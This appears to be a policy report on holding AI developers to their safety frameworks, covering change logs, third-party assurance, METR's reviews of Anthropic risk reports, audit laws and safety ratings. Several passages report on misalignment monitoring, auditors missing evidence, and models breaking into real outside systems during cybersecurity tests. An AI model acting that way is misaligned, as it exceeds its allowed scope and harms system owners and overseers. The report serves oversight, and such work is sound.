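| Who receives it | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days of the developer confirming the update |

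According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a developer's framework must also describe what would trigger an update. The law does not define a material modification, so a developer could argue that none of a dozen small changes was material, even if together they loosened the framework considerably. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further in one respect, requiring each regular assessment to cover any cases in which the company did not follow its framework, and the reasons.

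A company can explain why it changed something without listing what it changed. For example, Developer A might write that it had "updated its testing schedule in light of a better understanding of biological risk". That might be a good justification, but readers couldn't tell whether the company now tests more or less often. The EU's requirement to describe how the framework changed comes closer to requiring a list of changes, but an entry as vague as "adjusting the update cadence" might satisfy it.

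The publication deadline in California's SB 53 seems to allow a developer to loosen its framework on March 1, release a model under the new rules on March 10, and publish the new framework on March 31, although a court might hold the company to the version still on its website. A safer rule would be that no weakening takes effect until the developer has published it.

### A record that readers could use

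A good record of changes would have five parts, none of them expensive.

Every change to the text, however small, should get a new, permanent version number. Developers have replaced nine files in Zhu's collection without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta replaced its version 1.1 with a text that no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most capable existing ones.

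The developer should keep an online archive of every old version. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a change log covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the log against them. Officials could also keep copies, in case a company closes or redesigns its website.

A marked-up text, or redline, is the quickest way to make sure that no edit goes unnoticed. It isn't enough by itself, because readers have to pick out the important changes from among corrected commas and renumbered headings.

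**A list of changes with their direction.** Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say which way it went. Suppose Developer A moves from version 3 to version 4 of its framework, and its announcement mentions only "an updated testing schedule" and a new promise about stolen models. Its list would look like this:

| Commitment | Version 3 | Version 4 | Direction |
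|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons tests on the flagship | Every three months | Every six months | Weaker |
| Hacking ability that triggers extra safeguards | Solving 40% of a fixed set of problems | "Substantial" ability | Weaker |
| Outside testing of the internal model | By December 2027 | None | Removed |
| Telling officials about a stolen model | None | Within 72 hours | New |

The list should include a bridge like the one Tonello recommends for any change to a threshold, showing how the developer's current models rate under both versions. If Developer A's flagship model solves 45% of the hacking problems, it needs extra safeguards under version 3, but not under version 4 if the company's managers decide that 45% is not "substantial". The company would then have avoided a requirement by redefining it, much as the manufacturer met its target by selling a factory. With a bridge, readers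 could also tell if a company had described a weaker commitment as a technical recalibration, because a purely technical change should leave its models in the same categories.

When a commitment expires or a developer removes it, the developer should publish a **closing report** stating whether it met the commitment, what it had done so far, and what replaces it. Developer A, for example, would have to state that it had not yet hired anyone to test the internal model and no longer planned to. Closing reports would have exposed the disappearance of the 320 emissions targets. They would also help companies that admit failure, because less candid rivals would have to publish the same information.

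Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce the results of their emissions targets on dates set in advance, as they do with earnings, so journalists know when to look. AI developers could publish their closing reports on a fixed day each year. Someone would still have to read them, but the Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

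### When weakening a commitment is right

Developers can reasonably reply that frameworks have to change as knowledge grows, and that some commitments should be weakened. A company may have promised to run a test that every new model now passes, or to install a safeguard that turned out to block medical researchers but very few criminals. Microsoft says in both versions of its framework that scientific advances may remove the need for some requirements. If the press reports every weakened commitment, companies may keep bad rules to avoid embarrassment.

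But a developer that lists its changes can still change its commitments. The label "weaker" does not imply that the decision was unwise, and the developer can give its reasons beside it. Anthropic explained at length the largest change in version 3.0 of its framework. It had promised to pause the training of sufficiently capable models until its security was good enough, and it now promises to delay as needed only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. It said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". Critics can dispute that reasoning because they know about the change. They had much less chance to dispute the 27 changes that Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention.

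A harder problem is that a developer that must label every weakening may prefer to promise only "appropriate" testing from the start, because a vague commitment is difficult to weaken. Zhu found that developers already tend to remove numbers from their thresholds when they revise them. Labelling the removal of a number as a weakening, as in Developer A's list, discourages a company from making an existing promise vaguer, but it doesn't address a promise that was vague to begin with. The law would therefore also have to require specific commitments on the most serious dangers, such as how often a developer tests for them and what result would stop a release.

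## Having an outsider check the report

A developer can keep a complete record of its commitments and still be wrong about whether it met them. People outside the company can't see its test logs, so they have to take its word unless someone they trust has checked them. In sustainability reporting, an accountant or engineer hired by the company usually does this checking, which is called assurance. Much of the procedure would carry over to AI, along with its weaknesses.

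### From subject to conclusion

An assurance engagement starts with the subject, the exact statements the checker will examine. For a brewery, the subject might be last year's reported water use at all six plants. For Developer A, it might be the statement that the company ran 20 tests on its flagship model and that the model failed five.

The checker also needs criteria, the rules for judging the statement. The GHG Protocol supplies them for carbon emissions. Under the international assurance standards, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers must be able to see them. A promise to test models "appropriately" would not qualify as a criterion, because two competent checkers could look at the same facts and disagree about whether the company had kept it.

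The checker then gathers evidence, focusing on where the report is most likely to be wrong. At the brewery, the checker could compare the reported total with water bills and visit a plant to read the meters. At Developer A, the checker could start with the computing records, which show every test the company ran, and match each test to a reported result. Records that the report's writers cannot edit are stronger evidence than a manager's explanation. If the checker finds a mistake, the company usually corrects it before publication, so readers may never hear about it.

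The engagement ends with a written conclusion. The conclusion is clean if the checker found the statement acceptable, qualified if the checker found it acceptable except for a named problem, and adverse if the checker rejected it. If the checker couldn't get enough evidence, it must say so and decline to give a conclusion.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The wording of a clean conclusion depends on how much work the checker did:

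| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Questions to staff, comparisons with earlier years, some spot checks | Tests of the company's controls, and larger samples traced back to original records |
| At the brewery | Asks why water use fell by 15% and whether the explanation makes sense | Reads the meters at several plants and recalculates the total |
| Clean conclusion | Nothing came to the checker's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong | In the checker's opinion, the figure is right in all material respects |

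Limited assurance is cheaper, and companies have usually chosen it for their sustainability reports. Its conclusion is easy to misread, because "we found nothing wrong" sounds reassuring even when the checker didn't look very hard. Reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee either, since a checker can still miss well-hidden fraud.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose auditing standards most countries use, issued ISSA 5000, a general standard for checking sustainability reports, in November 2024. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. It covers both levels of assurance and works with any reporting rules that provide suitable criteria. Engineers and other non-accountants can use it if they follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as strict as those for accountants.

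ISSA 5000 requires the checker to consider fraud as well as error. For limited assurance, the checker assesses how likely each disclosure is to be materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the checker must also consider each way the disclosure could be wrong, such as leaving out a plant or counting a bill twice.

The EU planned to require limited assurance first and reasonable assurance later. In February 2026 it dropped the reasonable assurance requirement, in the same law that restricted the CSRD to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Those companies still need limited assurance every year, and the European Commission has until July 1, 2027 to adopt a common standard for it.

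The EU's checkers must also examine how a company decided which topics to report. AI rules could usefully require the same. An outsider who saw Developer A's reasons for dismissing a danger as too unlikely could at least report that the company had no evidence for its estimate.

### Whether assurance made reports better

Errors in a sustainability report are hard to count, so researchers can count the ones that companies later correct. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality*, found that companies were more likely to restate earlier figures if they had their reports assured. The researchers took this as a sign that the checkers were finding problems, although it looks at first like a bad result for assurance.

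Suppose two companies each publish ten wrong figures. The first hires a checker who finds six, and the second has no checker and notices only one. The first company publishes six corrections and has four errors left, while the second publishes one correction and has nine left. A reader who assumed that fewer corrections meant a more accurate report would wrongly trust the second company more.

The evidence is only correlational, however. Companies that pay for assurance tend to be large and publish more figures, so they have more to correct. Some restatements also reflect a new method rather than a mistake. The evidence would be more convincing if corrections rose after a company first hired a checker, then fell as it fixed the causes.

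In *Evidence of assurance enhancing the quality of voluntary environmental disclosures*, Moroney, Windsor and Aw (2012) scored the environmental disclosures of large Australian companies and found that assured disclosures scored higher. Scores did not differ significantly between disclosures checked by accountants and those checked by consultants. Here too, companies with good reports may simply have been more willing to have them checked.

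Assurance did much less to bring out bad news. Most of the 23 mining and energy reports in Boiral's study had been checked by an outsider, yet the reports clearly disclosed only a tenth of the damaging events he found. One likely reason is that companies often ask for assurance on only a few figures, such as direct emissions and injury rates. A checker can confirm all of these without asking about a spill that the company left out. The assurance statement lists the figures it covers, but readers may notice only that the report was assured.

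An AI developer could do the same by paying for assurance of only its flagship model's scores on two hacking tests and then advertising the system card as "independently assured". A better rule would require the developer to state on the first page which parts of the report the checker examined. The checker should also have to check the list of tests the developer ran, because omissions show up there first.

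### Who chooses and pays the checker

The company that publishes a sustainability report normally chooses the checker, sets the scope of the check and pays the fee, so a checker who is too strict may not get the job again.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that provides unusually good evidence on how much this matters. Industrial plants there had to hire environmental auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

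Under the old arrangement, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit at plants that were really above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a friendly auditor.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much. They would also be harder to copy in AI because, unlike a smokestack reading, a judgment about a model's intentions may have no right answer to check against. The other changes would be easy to copy. Each developer could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and pay them from it.

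Technical knowledge limits the choice of auditor. An accounting firm knows how to trace a number back to its source and has long experience of independence rules, but it may not notice that a test of hacking ability gave the model too little time. A small research group would notice, but may have friends at the company and little experience of formal audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lead auditor subcontract to specialists. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and use standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for an easy audit. A nonprofit body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Board has inspected the auditors of listed American companies since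 the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, because the public has no easy way to tell a two-week test from a two-year investigation:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What readers still have to trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, used through its programming interface for a few weeks, and a little non-public information | The company's account of its other models, and that the tested system matches the one in use | Yes. This is the best of current practice |
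| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, with partial access to their workings; extensive internal documents; staff interviews; some continuous monitoring. Takes months | That the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to the models' workings, and anything else the auditor wants to examine, over several years | That no very careful deception has escaped notice | Not yet |
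| AAL-4, very high | All the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making, with continuous checks designed to catch active deception | Very little | Not yet |

The names can mislead readers used to sustainability reports. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", which is also the accountants' term for their lower level of assurance. But an accountant giving limited assurance might check every emissions figure a company publishes, while an AAL-1 auditor typically looks at one AI system.

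The levels matter because an auditor can be right about one system and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms of it. An auditor might examine a company's best-behaved model and miss a riskier one, for example if Developer A offered only its flagship for audit. Engineers might loosen a filter the week after the auditor left. The public product might also be very secure while the computers that store the model's weights are not, so a thief could use the model without its safeguards.

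They therefore want audits to cover the whole company and to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. If one of those conditions changed, the conclusion would lapse automatically. This is a sensible rule for products that change every few weeks, but someone would have to tell readers promptly when a conclusion lapsed.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if governments adopted the proposal. That is a reason to look carefully at the recommendation for more auditing. It is less of a reason to doubt the paper's account of current limits, because auditors have little to gain from saying that they can't yet do the two most thorough kinds of audit.

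### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low. It breaks the part of its argument about misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, into eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that it has considered the relevant threats well enough. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this is not much of an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

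Anthropic also gave METR the internal version of the report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

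The reasons for this agreement matter as much as the agreement itself. A model that can't do much damage is safe whatever its aims, but that reassurance no longer applies once a more capable model arrives. Evidence that the safeguards work might last longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence on the models' aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

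This was a light review by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. METR relied entirely on the internal report and ran no new tests for the review, which therefore doesn't fit even AAL-1 very well. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company used the same terms to block a harsher one, readers might never find out.

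METR has gathered more of its own evidence on other occasions. When it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete, along with early results from unreleased tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using one assessor for all four companies is a promising way to make findings comparable.

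Outside review can also improve the report itself, as the studies of corrected sustainability figures suggest. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for planned changes, which let readers see what Anthropic had needed to fix. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

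METR had much more access when it examined the same subject in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. However, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so the company may have missed the crossing.

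According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers advance faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation. METR's access gave readers a better-informed judgement than in October, but the redactions meant they could check less of it. Any such review should, at a minimum, include the right to disclose redactions, so that readers can see where they are relying on trust.

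### Sampling Developer A's safeguard log

An auditor can be more definite about a narrow factual claim. Suppose Developer A announces that its safeguard log for last year contains no failures. The log has 50,000 entries, one for each attempt to hijack the flagship model. Deciding whether an attempt succeeded takes an expert several minutes, so the auditor reads a random sample.

The auditor reads 60 entries and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean entries is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 5%, the chance of 60 clean entries is 0.95^60, or a little under 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. That still allows for up to 2,500 failures in a log that is said to have none.

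A larger sample helps, but slowly. With no failures found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of entries:

| Entries read, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures that could remain in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% | About 2,500 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 500 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 50 |

Whether 300 entries are enough depends on the reader. Developer A's insurer, from the earlier example, expected to pay $1 million a year if one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and $10 million if one in 100 did. From a clean sample of 300, the insurer couldn't tell which amount to expect, and it would need about 3,000 entries to do so. The sample must also be random, because the result means almost nothing if Developer A picks the 60 entries.

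Sampling more of the log cannot reveal attempts that were never recorded. Suppose attackers made 52,500 attempts, but a fault kept 2,500 of them out of the log. If 1,000 of the missing attempts succeeded and none of the logged ones did, the true failure rate is about 1.9%. The auditor could still read all 50,000 entries, correctly find no failures, and give a clean conclusion.

The auditor can find missing entries by sampling in the other direction. This means starting from a separate record, such as the server's list of every request it received, taking a random sample of the attempted attacks in it, and looking for each one in the log. In this example, about one attempt in 21 is missing from the log, so a sample of 60, though too small to show much about the failure rate, has a 95% chance of including at least one missing attempt.

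Anthropic's reporting has already had this sort of gap. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic found that set while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

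An auditor sampling the original 141,000 transcripts would not have found the fourth incident, no matter how thorough the sampling. The gap came to light because the company had to assemble its records for an outsider, who had not yet drawn any conclusions from them. Outside checks can therefore be useful in practice even when the checker is no better than the company at spotting problems.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

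Illinois is the first state to require these checks. Its annual audits start in 2028, but the law has developers hire their own auditors, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. An annual audit can also go out of date quickly. If the auditor finishes in February and Developer A starts using a stronger internal model in April, the public won't get an independent view of how the company handled it until the following year. Because a developer can revise its framework during the year, the audit report should also state which version the auditor used for which months.

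California has started by regulating auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's office calls these the first American standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But the register doesn't oblige any developer to hire an auditor on it, and according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, it doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029. It may be most useful at first to companies in Illinois that have to find an auditor a year earlier.

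A new bill, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), would go considerably further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on December 7, 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The legislature has not yet voted on the bill, which may change a great deal before it does.

*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, describes a bill under which the state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so it would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue. SB 53 exempts such a start-up from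 its most extensive duties.

If the state assigned evaluators, developers could not choose lenient ones, and evaluators working on site can notice a change without waiting for the annual audit. But evaluators who work closely with the engineers every day may come to see things their way, or hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators every year or two would help, as would barring them from joining the company soon afterwards. California would also need enough qualified people. Before the bill appeared, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that the state needed to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

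### Auditing without settled criteria

The best objection to outside audits is that AI safety has no equivalent of the GHG Protocol, so auditors have no agreed rule for how much testing is enough or what score makes a model too dangerous to release. An auditor who reports that a developer's safeguards are adequate is therefore giving a personal opinion, and calling it an audit makes it seem more authoritative than it is. If regulators respond by writing a standard too soon, auditors may spend years checking that developers ran tests that no longer matter.

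This is right about general verdicts on safety. It has much less force against many of the statements that developers actually make:

| Statement by Developer A | Can an auditor check it now? |
|---|---|
| "We ran 20 tests and the model failed five." | Yes, by matching the results to the computing records |
| "We tested the version that customers use." | Yes, by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights |
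| "We tested for biological weapons every three months, as our framework promises." | Yes, from the dates on the test records |
| "Our safeguards are appropriate." | No, because the company has not defined "appropriate" |
| "The risk of a catastrophe is low." | Only as an expert opinion on the company's argument, like METR's |

Someone with access to the records could check the first three statements without a theory of AI safety. Audits have started without settled criteria before. Britain required companies to have their accounts audited from 1900, and early auditors could check that the cash existed even though the country's accountants didn't issue their first binding accounting standard until 1971.

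When a developer is checked against its own framework, it has written the criteria itself, so a company that promises little will pass easily while a more ambitious rival may fail. The audit can't correct this, but it can make the problem visible if the auditor has to list every commitment that is too vague to check. A framework that relied heavily on words like "appropriate" would produce a long list, which would embarrass the developer. As official guidance on testing improves, auditors could also begin to judge the quality of the tests.

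For now, auditors should keep factual findings separate from opinions about risk. An auditor of Developer A might give reasonable assurance that the system card reports every test the company ran on its flagship model, and state that it did not examine the internal model or judge the quality of the tests. A technical reviewer could then give an opinion on the risk in a separate document, with its reasons and a list of the evidence the company would not let it publish.

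## Scoring and ranking companies by their disclosures

Few people will read a dozen system cards, even if an auditor has checked every one, so rating organisations condense companies' disclosures into scores or grades that are easy to compare. Investors' spending on ESG ratings rose from $200 million in 2014 to $500 million in 2018. Universities and nonprofits now produce similar ratings of AI developers for free.

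A rater decides which qualities to judge, picks indicators for them, measures each company on the indicators and combines the results using weights. Suppose a brewery gets 80 out of 100 for water management, which has a weight of 60%, and 50 for worker safety, which has a weight of 40%. Its overall score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50, or 68.

*ESG Measurement and Impact* (Berg, 2022) lists three ways a second rater could give a company a different score. The rater could include another topic, such as lobbying (a difference in scope), judge workplace safety by compensation claims instead of reported injuries (a difference in measurement), or give safety more weight.

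### Why ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) compared six prominent ESG raters, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and KLD (the source of the data Khan and colleagues used to test SASB's lists). The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together.

The researchers sorted all the raters' indicators into a common set of categories to find out why the raters disagreed. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. Settling the weights, such as whether climate should count for more than labour rights, would have removed very little of the disagreement, although people often argue about them.

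Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influenced its marks in individual categories. For example, an analyst who admires Developer A's system card might give the company the benefit of the doubt on its treatment of whistleblowers. A score built from 100 items may therefore contain far fewer than 100 independent judgements.

### More disclosure, more disagreement

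*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, and that disagreement about a given company grew as it disclosed more. Credit raters, by contrast, agree more as companies publish more. The study compared the ESG ratings that MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics gave 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, and measured each company's disclosure with a Bloomberg score.

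Companies choose how much to disclose, so something else about them might have caused both the increase in disclosure and the increase in disagreement. The study therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. After each new rule, disagreement about the affected companies rose relative to companies elsewhere.

The likely explanation is that raters treat silence in similar ways. If a company says nothing about a topic that matters in its industry, they tend to assume the worst, and if the topic is minor, they assume the company is average. Once the company publishes its injury rate, for example, each rater has to decide whether that rate is good, and they may disagree. Governance contributed little to the effect, probably because investors have had decades to agree on what good governance looks like.

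Raters also disagree more about outcomes than about inputs such as policies, according to the American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*, a summary of the published study. Two raters can agree that a mine has a safety policy but may differ over whether three injuries a year is a lot. In AI, they will agree on whether a developer has a safety framework but disagree about what a 5% failure rate means. Such disagreement gives raters a reason to prefer indicators about policies, although outcomes matter more.

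Disagreement among raters is not a good reason for companies to disclose less. If three raters all give a company that discloses nothing 50 out of 100, they agree only because they made the same guess. However, the American Accounting Association links disagreement to more volatile share prices and a lower chance that a company raises outside financing.

### GRI's letter grades

GRI's grades failed in a different way, because readers mistook a report's grade for a grade of the company itself. From 2006, a company could claim a C if it reported on at least 10 of GRI's indicators, a B for at least 20, and an A if it reported on every core indicator or explained any it left out. It could add a plus sign if an outsider had checked the report.

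A coal company with rising emissions could therefore get an A+, while a clean small manufacturer that reported on ten indicators got a C. Unlike the A for cleanliness in a Los Angeles restaurant window, an A on a sustainability report mostly meant that the company had answered many questions. Those answers were not necessarily candid, since the top-graded reports in Boiral's study left out or obscured most of the damaging events he found. GRI dropped the letters from its next guidelines, in 2013, and instead required companies to state whether they had followed the "core" or "comprehensive" option, neither of which implies good performance.

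### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known score for AI disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people build other products on. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, about how a company built its flagship model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle any differences. The company can then contest the result.

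The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Much of the drop in 2025 comes from changes in the index rather than a decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

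The companies changed as well. Five that had averaged about 63 in 2024 left the index, and four newcomers averaged about 22. The table uses the published scores to remove some of these effects:

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored that year (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

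Nearly two thirds of the fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. The remaining six points come from stricter indicators and any real loss of openness, but only nine indicators stayed the same, too few to separate the two effects with confidence. Individual companies' scores also moved a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, by 16, while OpenAI fell by 14, Meta by 29 and the French company Mistral by 37.

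Some of the loss was real, because companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but in 2025 it didn't name one. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had disclosed the size of its training data and the energy use and carbon emissions from training, then withheld all three. Examples like these are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point drop in the average.

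### Who writes the report

In 2023 the index team searched for public information about each company. In 2024 it asked companies to write their own reports. In 2025 seven companies wrote their own, and the team wrote reports for the other six. The seven scored an average of 54, compared with 25 for the other six.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher. A company can add facts that no outsider could find, such as an organisation chart, and secretive companies are less likely to volunteer a report. The researchers tested this with six indicators that depend on inherently public information, such as whether anyone can download the model, so it should hardly matter who wrote the report. The companies that wrote their own still scored higher, by 4.6 points to 3.5. They seem to be more open, but not twice as open, so some of their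 overall lead comes from submitting a report.

The large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored between 66 and 95. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking can push the worst performers to improve while giving large developers little reason to aim for the top.

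The index also does not measure how much a company's secrets matter to public safety. IBM got the highest score, 95, but it told the researchers that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, which is tiny by frontier standards, so its secrets are probably not the ones that matter most. Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets the same credit for naming its computing provider as for publishing its tests of the model's risks. The researchers sometimes award the point to a company that says it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it, much as GRI gave credit for explained omissions.

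### Grades for safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks for SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best developer on every criterion:

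| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The peer ceiling is more useful than the ranking, because a developer can't easily call a commitment impractical when a rival has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where, for example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk and the median developer scored zero. No developer reached 25% on setting a maximum acceptable level of risk, which suggests that the whole industry has yet to work out how to do it.

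Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't measure how safe the company is or how well it manages risk compared with an airline. Several developers have also revised their frameworks since, so their scores apply to older versions. But the researchers published a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of developer and criterion, so readers can find the exact judgement they disagree with.

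### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has the broadest scope. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance, and information sharing. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades. An A counts as 4 points and an F as 0.

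| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the Institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. As with the transparency index, they may be the more responsible companies, or they may have given the experts more to praise. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. xAI skipped it this time and fell from fourth place to seventh, but the grades don't show how much not answering contributed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

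The index has no fixed weights within each area, so each expert decides what matters most. This lets a specialist give due importance to a serious failing that a formula would treat as one item among many. It also makes the grades hard to check, because the Institute publishes the evidence but keeps individual experts' grades confidential. A C could mean that all seven experts thought a company mediocre, or that three gave it an A, three an F and one a C.

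The index does better on continuity. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major incidents and military use.

Eight companies appear in both this index and the 2025 transparency index. The two rankings of these companies have a correlation of about 0.79, although DeepSeek comes fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. Most pairs of ESG raters agreed less closely than this, but eight companies is a very small sample. Both sets of graders also relied heavily on the same public documents, so a misleading system card could lead them to make the same mistake.

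### Two raters, one set of weights

Raters can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts even if they agree on scope and weights. Suppose two raters compare two fictional companies, Developer A and Developer B, and both give 40% of the score to testing, 40% to safeguards and 20% to incident reporting.

To score testing, Rater 1 counts the results each company published. Developer A published 12 and Developer B published eight, so A gets 100 and B gets 67. Rater 2 calculates the share of its test results that each company published. Developer A ran 20 tests, so it gets 60, while Developer B published all its results and gets 100.

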